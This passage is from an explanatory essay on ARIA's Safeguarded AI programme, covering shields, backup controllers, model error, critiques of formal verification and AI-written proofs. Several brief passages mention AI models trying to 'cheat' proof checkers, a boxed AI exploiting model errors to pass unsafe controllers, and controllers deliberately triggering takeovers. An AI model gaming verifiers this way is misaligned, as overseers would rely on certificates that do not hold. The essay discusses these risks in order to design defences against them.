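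For example, the transformer from the section on environment models might have a limit of 0.001 on its probability of failure over two steps. At full load, a normal transformer becomes hot with probability 0.05. If it stays normal, it can't fail in the one remaining step, so the hot state can have a risk budget of 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. A hot transformer fails with probability 0.1 at full load, which is over the budget, and 0.01 at reduced load, which is within it. The controller could also choose between the two at random, with a 1/9 chance of full load, which gives an average risk of exactly 0.02.

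The budget limits the total risk for the same reason that the gambler with £1 rarely reaches £100. The budget is a supermartingale, meaning that it does not rise on average at any step, and it must equal 1 in any failed state. The probability of failure is therefore at most the starting budget.

The controller has to divide its allowed risk among the possible outcomes before chance decides which one occurs. Suppose a vehicle ends up on one of two roads with equal probability, each road has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A controller that takes the shortcut on only one road meets the limit, but one that takes it on both always crashes. A shield that observes only the road taken has no information about what the controller would have done on the other. Allowing both shortcuts is therefore unsafe, while blocking either one interferes with a controller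 that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use this structure to prove that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee a probabilistic limit without interfering with at least one safe controller.

The paper's own "online" shield therefore chooses which risks to permit. At first it allows only the safest actions. After each run, it also allows the riskier actions that the controller proposed, as long as the worst controller it would then allow still meets the limit. It must not add actions during a run, because it would then permit the shortcut on whichever road the vehicle was on.

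Heck and colleagues tested several shields on an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell below shows the probability of failure, then the share of actions blocked.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Limit on each step | Online shield | Safest actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management on a battery | 1% | 47.9% | 47.9%, 0% blocked | 1.0%, 21% blocked | 0%, 23% blocked |
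| Drone delivery, small map | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0%, 0% blocked | 16.0%, 46% blocked | 0%, 79% blocked |
| Drone delivery, large map | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9%, 9% blocked | 19.7%, 27% blocked | 0%, 84% blocked |

In the first task, the limit on each step had no effect, and the risk stayed at almost 48 times the permitted total. In the last task, this limit worked better than the online shield, but no theorem guaranteed that it would. Using a probabilistic limit that accepts some risk cut the share of blocked actions from 79% to 46% on the small drone map, but made hardly any difference in power management. The share of blocked actions is only a rough guide to lost performance, since one blocked action may matter more than a hundred others.

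Developers can also use a shield during training. ARIA's reason is that the controller then doesn't spend training time on actions that the verifier would reject. (A boxed AI would train controllers in simulation, where failures hurt nobody.) Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained shielded controllers on six small simulated tasks, the largest with about 100,000 states. The controllers stayed within their risk limits throughout training and came close to the maximum reward in the four tasks that involved reaching a goal on a grid. They learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded controllers, especially in two tasks where the direct route led through lava and the controller had to find a detour. The shield should stay on after training, since a controller that has never experienced the consequences of a blocked action may not have learned to avoid it.

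These shields need a complete model of everything relevant to safety, which ARIA's experts would have to supply. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing a range for each probability and guarding against the worst case. It can estimate the ranges from samples at a stated confidence. Other methods replace part of the model with a trained network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains one to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre will end safely, and the guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurate such a network is. ARIA's checker could not accept either method without a proven bound on the network's error.

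### Systems that cannot stop

Braking is a good backup because a stationary vehicle usually stays safe, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) describes "inevitable collision states", in which no control input can prevent a later crash. In a narrow valley, an aircraft may enter such a state long before it hits anything, because the slope ahead is steeper than it can climb and the valley is too narrow to turn round in.

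For an aircraft, the backup has to be a manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a collision-avoidance system that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when the projected recovery path would meet the ground, then returns control as soon as the danger has passed. Pilots trusted it partly because they already knew the manoeuvre from training. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses a level 180-degree turn as the backup for an F-16 that must stay inside a permitted area, and counts a state as safe only if the aircraft can complete the turn from there within its limits.

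Such a turn takes a lot of room. At the simulated F-16s' speed of about 246 m/s, a turn of 3 degrees per second has a radius of 4.7 km, so turning round takes a minute and requires a strip of air 9.4 km wide. The aircraft must have that space available at every moment, even if the advanced controller never needs it.

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene. This plan is permanently safe in a model that ignores fuel, but safe for only perhaps an hour in one that includes it. With fuel included, the induction proves safety only until the stored plan ends, and that plan gets shorter at each step if the module rejects every new proposal. To maintain a full hour's guarantee, each accepted action has to come with a new one-hour plan. This kind of backup fits ARIA's request for guarantees over a finite period, but somebody has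 to be able to solve the problem within that period.

A power grid is harder still, because its backup has to keep supplying customers. Switching everything off would protect the equipment but cause the blackout that the controller was supposed to prevent. In the earlier example of two parallel power lines, if one disconnects, the other carries 20 megawatts more than its safe limit, and the controller has ten minutes to respond. Suppose the backup plan is to draw those 20 megawatts from a 25-megawatt battery near the customers. The check must then ensure that at least 20 megawatts of battery power are always free. If the controller proposes to sell 10 megawatts, the module has to reject the sale because only 15 would remain free, even though both lines are well within their limits at the time. If the battery stores 40 megawatt-hours, it can supply the 20 megawatts for two hours.

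The backup may also fail. If each takeover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong and the main controller triggers 100 of them a year, the yearly risk is about 1%. A hostile controller could trigger far more, so the guarantee has to either limit the number of takeovers or hold for the largest number the controller could trigger.

When the battery runs out, the only option left may be to disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their supply. A backup controller can do this reliably, but the specification has to define how many customers may lose power, and for how long, before the result counts as a failure.

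## When the real environment departs from the model

The battery in the backup plan stored 40 megawatt-hours when the engineers wrote the model. After some years of use it might store only 30. The certificate would still pass the checker, because neither the certificate nor the model has changed, but the battery would run out after an hour and a half instead of two hours.

A certificate proves a statement about the model. If M is the set of all behaviours that the model allows, and b is the certified bound, the statement is

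P_m(failure) ≤ b for every m in M.

If the real system behaves like some member of M, its probability of failure is at most b. If it doesn't, the controller may still be safe, but the certificate gives no information about the probability of failure.

Suppose the engineers think there is a probability q that the real system lies outside M. Then the most they can claim is

P(failure) ≤ q + (1 - q)b.

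With q = 1% and b = 1/10,000, this comes to 1.01%. Reducing b to 6 in 10 billion brings it down to 1.00%. Once b is much smaller than q, a tighter certificate hardly helps, so the engineers should spend their effort on improving the model.

### Draughts twice as strong

In the heated room, the certificate V = exp(25x²) showed that the chance of a 1-degree deviation within 100 steps is at most about 6 in 10 billion. That calculation assumed draughts with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, but suppose the real figure is 0.2.

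The formula for the expected value of V after one step works only if 2λs² is less than 1. With λ = 25 and s² = 0.04 it is 2, so the expected value is infinite and the old certificate fails at every state. The engineers need a flatter function. With V = exp(6.25x²), 2λs² is 0.5, as it was before, and the expected rise is again at most 0.414. But V at failure is now only e^6.25, or about 518, so the bound is

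(1 + 41.4) / 518 ≈ 0.08.

This is more than 100 million times the old bound. A somewhat steeper function, exp(8.75x²), improves it only to about 0.04.

The actual chance of failure also rises, from below 1 in 10¹⁵ with the weaker draughts to about 1 in 700 with the stronger ones. The stronger draughts make the temperature settle at a standard deviation of 0.23 degrees, so failure is only 4.3 standard deviations away. If the specification allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the controller easily meets it in the model, but its chance of failure in the room is about 14 times the limit.

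The old certificate tolerates some error in the standard deviation. It still gives a bound of about 2 in 100 million if the true value is 0.12, 20% higher than in the model, but gives no useful bound at 0.13, which is 30% higher.

### How models go wrong

The model of the room used the right equation with one wrong number in it. Engineers can often find such errors by taking more measurements, but a mechanism missing from the model is harder to find.

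On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. The grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it had planned for. But the disturbance destabilized the voltage controls of a large offshore wind farm, and the farm lost 737 megawatts. A steam turbine at a gas plant also stopped, and small generators across the country disconnected themselves, which removed roughly another 500 megawatts. Automatic protection then cut off about 1.1 million customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

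A model that treated these losses as independent would have made the combination look almost impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². For n = 1,000, this is one in a million. But if a single event, such as a lightning strike, disables both components once in 10,000 cases, the true rate of joint failure is about 100 times higher.

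A controller that works correctly can also fail when its sensors give false readings. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. In the room example, a thermometer that reads half a degree too high makes the controller keep the room half a degree too cold. With the original weak draughts, this error alone raises the chance of failure within 100 steps to about 1 in 1,400.

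An opponent can look for whatever the model leaves out. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Historical data on centrifuge faults would not have given a useful probability for such an attack. Set-valued uncertainty does not require a probability, but it covers only the attacks that the modellers thought to include.

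Finally, the controller may change its own environment. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowd. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. A grid controller could cause something similar if it lowered prices at night and thousands of car owners set their chargers to start at the same minute. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations. Old data would then be a poor guide even if it was accurate when collected.

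### How much data a small probability needs

The calculation used earlier for the power grid gives a simple general rule. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability p is given by

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

To support a probability of 1 in 10,000, the engineers therefore need about 30,000 trials without an occurrence. They can't run these trials in a fast simulator, because the simulator is the model in question. If each trial is four weeks of operating a real grid, 30,000 trials take about 2,300 years.

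Engineers can do better by measuring parts of the system rather than waiting for the whole system to fail. Suppose they measure 100 draughts and find a standard deviation of 0.1. If draughts follow a normal distribution, the 95% upper limit on the true standard deviation is about 0.113. With that value, the certificate exp(25x²) still gives a bound of about 1 in a billion.

However, a method with 95% confidence may miss the true value 5% of the time, a far larger risk than 1 in a billion. At 99.99% confidence, the upper limit rises to 0.134, and a suitable certificate bounds the failure probability at about 4 in 100,000. Adding the 1 in 10,000 chance that the limit is too low gives the whole procedure a failure probability of at most 1.4 in 10,000, which is respectable but much weaker than 6 in 10 billion.

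With 10,000 measurements, the upper limit at 99.99% confidence falls to 0.103, so this kind of error soon becomes manageable. The shape of the distribution remains a problem. A set of 10,000 measurements has only about a 50% chance of including a draught above 0.4 degrees, so it is little help in judging whether larger draughts are as rare as a normal distribution implies. In the earlier example of rare gusts, a sample of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no gust.

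Estimates of very small probabilities therefore have to rely partly on theory. An engineer may know that a window can't open more than a few centimetres, or that two power lines share no equipment. Such knowledge can extend the calculation well beyond the data, but the result is only as reliable as the knowledge.

### The price of pessimism

The engineers could also assume the worst and write 0.2 into the model from the start. They would then have to reject the original controller, because at 0.2 it fails about once in 700 runs and the specification allows only one failure in 10,000.

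A controller that corrects the whole deviation at every step would pass. Its closed loop is x' = w, so the room fails only if a single draught changes the temperature by more than 1 degree, or five standard deviations. The probability of that is about 6 in 10 million per step, or at most 6 in 100,000 over 100 steps. But this controller works the heating much harder, and the owner pays for that every day even if the draughts turn out to be weak.

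Nora Ammann defends this kind of caution in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact, since a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. She is right that a guarantee doesn't need a perfect simulation. But her argument doesn't show how pessimistic a model must be before it includes the real system, or whether any useful controller could still be proved safe against it.

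### Checking the model during operation

Once the controller is running, the operators can test whether the data still fit the model. In the room, each draught is

w = x' - x - u,

and the operators can calculate it from two temperature readings and the heating. A simple test takes the last 30 draughts, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. If the model is right, the result should be near 0.1, and it exceeds 0.141 only once in 1,000 tests. If the draughts have doubled, it exceeds 0.141 about 99% of the time. Over 30 steps the stronger draughts cause a failure only about 4 times in 10,000, so the operators will usually learn about the change in time to switch to a backup controller.

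This test also raises false alarms, about one every three and a half months for each quantity if readings come every five minutes and the test runs once every 30 readings. On a grid with 1,000 such quantities, there would be one every two and a half hours. The operators could make the test stricter, so that each quantity gives a false alarm once in a million tests, but it would then miss a doubling about 10% of the time instead of 1%.

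A test of this kind works when the change in conditions can be detected before it causes harm. With the rare gusts, nothing shows that the model is wrong until the failure occurs. An attacker who falsifies the readings, as the Stuxnet attack did, can hide the change unless the operators have independent sensors.

ARIA wanted monitoring to focus on the assumptions that the safety proof uses. That would reduce false alarms, since an unexpected reading matters much less if the proof doesn't depend on it. Operators can also limit how long they rely on any one model. Ammann quotes a proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues to deploy a system for a fixed period and then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A grid operator might refit the model every month, but would need a new certificate each time.

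A safety certificate holds only if the real environment behaves as the model says, so it makes sense to monitor for signs that it doesn't. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the idea of monitoring but called it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be a good objection if the guarantee were unconditional, and the critic is right that the word "guaranteed" suggests something stronger than a conditional certificate.

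### From simulation to hardware

When engineers move a controller from a simulator to a machine, they find out how good the model was. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to win 13 of its 29 matches against people of varied skill. But nobody had a certified bound on the approximation's error, the robot had no safety certificate, and losing a point is much less harmful than causing a blackout.

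In a 2020 case study, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues trained a dozen neural networks to steer a small racing car using laser distance measurements, tried to formally verify them, and then tested them on the real car. Verification was strongly correlated with safe driving where the surroundings resembled the model, but the researchers found patterns of faulty laser readings that the model did not cover. The proofs also described a simplified car, because the verification tools could handle only about 40 laser beams and a typical scan has 1,081.

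*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes flight tests on a real F-16, in which a run-time check corrected a human pilot's commands when they would have broken limits on acceleration, altitude or position. The tests show that such a check can work on a fast and dangerous machine. But aircraft engineers know the F-16 extremely well, and the commands came from a human pilot rather than a learned controller that might exploit weaknesses in the model.

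To carry a certificate over to hardware, engineers can add the difference between simulator and machine to the model as an extra disturbance. For the room, the closed loop becomes

x' = 0.5x + w + e,

where e is the modelling error and may take any value up to some limit. If the limit is 0.25 degrees, a constant error can hold the room half a degree off target, as the bad thermometer did. The certificate has to allow for this at every state, including states that the machine never visited during the measurements.

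ARIA planned to demonstrate its learned controller in simulation. A separate part of the programme would then have helped an organisation deploy such a system. The simulated demonstration could have shown that the proofs and the training work, but it would not have tested whether the guarantee holds outside the simulator.

### Dickson's five objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives a five-part argument that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future.

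Proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered the logic of the design, but not the landing itself or hardware faults such as a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson concludes that engineers can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

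Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, and proposes cautious models and run-time monitoring in response. The history of bridge building partly supports her. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory, though still only a model, later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

But bridge design rules are written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A boxed AI might not want its controller to be safe, and even without hostile aims it searches for whatever scores well in the model. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 acceptable controllers look safe only because of an error in the model. Choosing at random would select one of them 1% of the time. If the same error also makes those 10 look cheaper to run than the rest, a system that searches for the cheapest controller will select one of them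 every time. Models for ARIA's scheme therefore have to be better than models that are good enough for honest engineers.

Dickson's second objection is that the worst threats are too complicated to model. His example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products can't harm anyone. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was close to the limit of the field. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that nobody has to simulate a body. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. She acknowledges that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

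Even this cautious check may be out of reach. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals that depend on such biological models are "wildly past the state of the art", partly because they need quantum chemistry and partly because biologists don't know what much of our RNA does. Steve Omohundro suggests a more practical approach in the comments on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that, but the proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement about which sequences are harmful.

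The third objection concerns data about the starting state. Dickson points out that a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that only exact predictions require complete data, and that a bound can allow for a range of starting states. How well this works depends on whether the system amplifies small differences. The room halves them at every step, so an uncertainty of 2 degrees shrinks to 0.002 after ten steps. In a system that doubles them, an uncertainty of 0.001 grows to about 1 over ten steps.

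Fourth, Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. He doubts that even human-level AI would be enough, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant science. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling considerably, much as they already speed up programming. But her figures are mostly about proofs. Success on one benchmark of formal mathematics rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have since gone well beyond that. So far, the poor results with TLA+ specifications support Dickson's view on modelling, although those tests measured unaided drafts.

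His last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a particular machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and notes that people would also have to trust the hardware. Such methods can show that nobody has altered the software, but not that a vehicle's brakes still grip as well as the model assumes, so inspection and maintenance remain necessary.

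Dickson and Martinez Suñe also disagree about what the advocates promise. Dickson says that most of them expect failure rates of effectively zero. Martinez Suñe calls this inaccurate, since a specification may itself allow some probability of harm. Each is right about some advocates, since Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees as probabilities, while Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about AI that provably never lies or escapes. Dickson replied that a guarantee allowing a 1% chance of producing a dangerous virus would be of little use, particularly when people are trying to misuse the machine. That is true of viruses, but for a grid, a proven limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of failure could be very useful.

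### Domains known and predictable in principle

ARIA avoided many of these problems by restricting its first applications. Each had to be "known in principle", meaning scientists broadly agree on how it works and engineers can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should come from the number of parts. Each also had to be "predictable in principle", so that small differences at the start don't overwhelm everything else. Candidates included electricity grids, mobile networks, supply chains and medical devices.

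For such applications, the restriction largely resolves Dickson's objections about complexity and starting data, because engineers already have good equations for power lines and don't need a map of a person's brain. His doubts about AI assistance also matter less, since experts can adapt existing models. Meeting the last objection is an ordinary engineering task if the operator owns the equipment and can inspect it. But the first objection still applies, as the 2019 blackout happened in a domain that satisfies both criteria about as well as any.

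ARIA didn't apply the criteria very strictly. Its list of areas to explore also included weather prediction, epidemics and robots that work around people. Weather is the standard example of a system in which small differences grow, and nobody can control it. By contrast, a controller that measures a machine often can hold it steady even if it is unstable, as flight computers do with some fighter aircraft.

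Human behaviour can depart from the model even on a power grid. Ammann considers the approach less suitable where the result depends on individual choices that don't average out. Household demand usually averages out. If each household's use varies by 50% and a million households act independently, their average varies by only 0.05%. If half of them respond to the same price signal or the same app, the average varies much more, and the controller may have sent that signal itself. A model can account for such shared responses only if the people who wrote it anticipated them.

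The objections still largely apply outside such domains. Ammann agrees that a formal specification of safety looks out of reach for chatbots, because people can discuss anything with them. But she also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it. Ammann's plan avoids the question by keeping the AI in a box and releasing only narrow products, which she hopes could together cover a wide range of work. Neither she nor Dalrymple and colleagues offer such a model for an AI system that talks to people directly.

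## Whether certified controllers are competitive and need dedicated research

Narrow products can cover a wide range of work only if companies choose them over ordinary AI or their existing control software, and that choice depends on cost and performance. Whether certified controllers need dedicated research is a separate question. General-purpose AI systems might soon produce them without a dedicated programme, or the controllers might take years of dedicated work and still cost too much. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning effort because of its view on the need for dedicated research, so the cancellation is weak evidence on whether anyone would buy the controllers.

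### How ARIA's plan changed

ARIA published its first thesis in early 2024 and started the programme in mid-2024. It wanted to produce useful controllers and also to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeeper" checks.

The machine-learning part had two phases. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* gives a budget of £1 million for the first, in which up to five teams would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The second opened on 25 June 2025 and would give one non-profit £18 million to carry out the whole research agenda during 2026 and 2027. Applicants had to raise at least £3.6 million more from other funders and apply by 1 October. ARIA had by then funded "a handful" of teams in the first phase, but its archive of the calls doesn't include their names or links to their proposals.

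On 28 November 2025, ARIA published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why it had stopped the selection. He had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids, but let the existing teams finish their projects. Ammann became programme director, with Dalrymple as her technical adviser.

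In the thesis of May 2026, "Technical Area 2" refers to applications, where it previously referred to machine learning. The initial focus is cybersecurity, and ARIA hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. That June, Ammann advertised a £20 million call for verified security software in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters). A later notice, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* (Innovate UK Business Connect, 2026), offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build. By November 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals at any time and reviewing them every quarter.

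### The argument from general progress

Dalrymple said that a dedicated team had lost much of its value because ARIA now expected many of the capabilities it needed "to come online soon by default". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. General AI systems are improving faster than ARIA expected when it designed the programme.
2. They will keep improving at a similar rate during the two years in which the team would have worked.
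3. The improvement extends to the skills that the workflow needs.
4. A dedicated team would therefore gain too little time to justify its cost, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

For the first premise, Dalrymple relied on METR, a non-profit that measures the length, in skilled human working time, of software tasks that a model fails half the time. He said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later reduced its recent figures by up to 20%, but the increase is still large. By May 2026 the newest model had reached the limit of about 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure, so the second premise has held up so far.

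But METR measures work on software. Whether the same progress produces certificates for a power grid depends on the third premise, about which there is now a lot of evidence.

### Proofs about mathematics and programs

Proof-writing is an unusually convenient skill to train in AI systems because a proof checker can immediately and reliably determine whether a proof is correct. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two AI systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard undergraduate exam, with proofs in Lean. Another system wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prizewinning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. People had prepared a plan for the 8-dimensional proof, but the system worked directly from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

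The cost of verified software has also fallen sharply. Ammann's letter puts the proof of seL4, an operating-system core, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line and a half per working day. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line for AI-written proofs about cryptographic code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified a library in 11.4 hours for $466.99. Cryptographic code is easier to verify than an operating system, so these figures exaggerate the fall in cost. In a closer comparison, a talk by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that one proof about a programming language took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it.

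In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof. Its agents verified important parts of the messaging app Signal's encryption in four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million more to show that the compiled program follows it. They marked 1% of the code for people to review, which is still about 65,000 lines if it refers to the Lean code.

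People had usually done some of the hard work beforehand. The $466.99 run started with specifications of the library's top-level functions and a collection of trusted facts, although the system wrote the specifications of the internal functions itself. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents moved a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks, but they could follow the original compiler's finished proofs. In *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 proved all 79 required properties of a blockchain contract in 6,052 lines, but the contract was also a translation of one written for another verification language.

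*TLAPS-Bench* (2026) is a harder test in which AI agents try to prove properties of real computer systems described in TLA+. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 properties in the evaluation (44.3%). Many of these proofs depend on finding an inductive invariant, the software counterpart of the heated room's invariant sets, so this is the software result closest to proving a controller safe.

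The models still try to "cheat" the checker, according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software*, and *TLAPS-Bench* has safeguards against this. General progress in AI therefore doesn't remove the need for a trusted checker, even if an ordinary commercial AI system writes the proofs.

### Certificates for physical systems

Two benchmarks test whether general models can find certificates for physical systems. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) asked two models to find barrier functions for 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 and GPT-4o solved 17. The researchers then ran each model inside a program that looked up similar solved problems, tested every proposal and returned counterexamples, much like the learner-verifier loop. This raised the scores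 to 90 and 46.

Both sides of the argument can cite these results. The better model solved 24 more problems than the weaker one with a single prompt and 44 more inside the program. The program added 49 solved problems for the better model and 29 for the weaker one. So general progress and special-purpose engineering mattered about equally, although the engineering was done by four researchers rather than an £18 million organisation.

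Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, set stricter conditions. Earlier work sometimes replaced functions such as sines with approximations that the solvers could handle, whereas they required a proof about the exact equations. In one example, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller and the function

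W = 1 - x₁² - x₂².

W is positive at every starting state and negative throughout the disc. To show that the system can never get from one to the other, it is enough to prove that W is rising wherever it equals zero, which is on the circle of radius 1. With the proposed controller, its rate of change is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 - 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least -0.7 and the last is never negative, so W rises at a rate of at least 0.3. The only logic solver that could accept this condition timed out after 30 seconds. An AI agent proved it in Lean on its third attempt, using the error messages from the first two.

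The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77.1%), compared with 60% when the model had one attempt and no feedback. Logic solvers alone would have left 22 of the 81 unresolved. Cao, Song and colleagues also proved in Lean that their proof rules are sound, which guards against false theorems like the ones control researchers have published.

However, these systems are deterministic, so there is no failure probability to bound. Many are also easy to control. The example above has a separate control for each of its two state variables, and one of the published *BarrierBench* examples has four state variables, each with its own control of unlimited strength. A grid operator, by contrast, has far fewer controls than quantities to keep within limits. In another example, the state shrinks to a hundredth of its size at every step, so almost any sensible function would work as a certificate.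 The certificates are also short formulas about other short formulas, rather than about neural networks with thousands of weights.

The mathematical libraries for physical systems are new. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents an open library for proofs about stability, but only as a foundation. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes new checkers for tools that track all the states a continuous system can reach. GPT Astra helped program the checkers, but the human authors developed the main theorem and the structure of the proofs.

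The third premise is therefore well supported for proofs about software and partly supported for simple physical systems. It remains largely untested for random systems with learned controllers, which were the reason for the £18 million. The best results for those systems still come from specialists such as Badings and colleagues and Kong and colleagues, who wrote their own programs and rarely handled more than three state variables. The poor scores on TLA+ specifications suggest that writing the environment model is another weakness.

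### The case for dedicated work

Dalrymple expects general AI to acquire these skills partly because ARIA will help it to. He wants to release the tools as open source so that AI companies can train their models on tasks whose answers a trusted checker can grade. This could work very well, but the capabilities would not then arrive entirely "by default". Companies already have plenty of software and mathematics to train on, and much less reason to build training tasks about random disturbances in a power grid.

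ARIA gave up on a dedicated machine-learning organisation, but it still funds specialised research of this kind. Its theory teams include Mirco Giacobbe's group in Birmingham, which works on supermartingale certificates, and a company that is developing faster verification of neural networks. The 2026 thesis includes certificates for a neural network that controls a grid among the things its tools should support.

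The £18 million would also have bought a secure facility and an organisation fit to run it, which better models are unlikely to provide. An AI company that can produce certificates may not want to keep its best system in a box and sell only narrow products.

The fourth premise depends on how much time a dedicated team would save. Suppose certified controllers would be worth £200 million a year once widely used. A team that brought this forward by six months would create £100 million of value, so an £18 million grant would pay for itself if the team's chance of success was above 18%. A team that brought it forward by one month would create about £17 million, and the grant would lose money even if success was certain. Dalrymple evidently thought that a team would save little time and that the applicants were unlikely to succeed, and on those assumptions he was right to stop. If regulators or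 customers cause the longest delays, earlier certificates may not bring the benefits forward at all.

ARIA had planned to test whether dedicated research is needed. Its June 2025 call asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to forecast how much of their own progress would come from general improvements in AI. A published comparison of a general-purpose agent and a specialist team working on the same random system would be much better evidence than results about encryption software.

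### What a certified controller has to beat

ARIA wanted its controllers to outperform uncertified AI, but some industries hardly use uncertified AI. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one of nine application projects, SAGEflex, which concerns electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the British grid. Millions of these devices could adjust their electricity use to help balance supply and demand, and reinforcement learning could teach them to coordinate. According to the university, grid operators and the companies that manage such devices have not adopted reinforcement learning because it lacks safety guarantees. A certified controller would therefore compete there with conventional software, which is easier to outperform than uncertified AI.

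Where companies are free to use uncertified AI, whether a certified controller is competitive depends on who pays for failures. For example, an uncertified grid controller might save £10 million a year but have a 1% yearly chance of causing a £500 million blackout, giving an expected net benefit of £5 million a year. A certified controller might save only £7 million a year, cost £1 million a year to keep certified, and have a 0.01% yearly chance of causing the blackout, provided the model of the grid is right. Its expected net benefit is £5.95 million a year, so it is better for society. But if the operator has to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the uncertified controller is worth £9 million a year to the operator and the certified one £5.99 million. Better certificates would not change the operator's choice, but a law making it liable for more of the damage might.

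ARIA has become less hopeful that others will accept such restrictions. It says that the speed of AI progress has disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. The 2026 thesis adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple had anticipated the objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway, and ARIA now concedes much of it. That concession doesn't affect the case for certificates in industries where a regulator must approve a controller before it is used.

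### What regulators ask for

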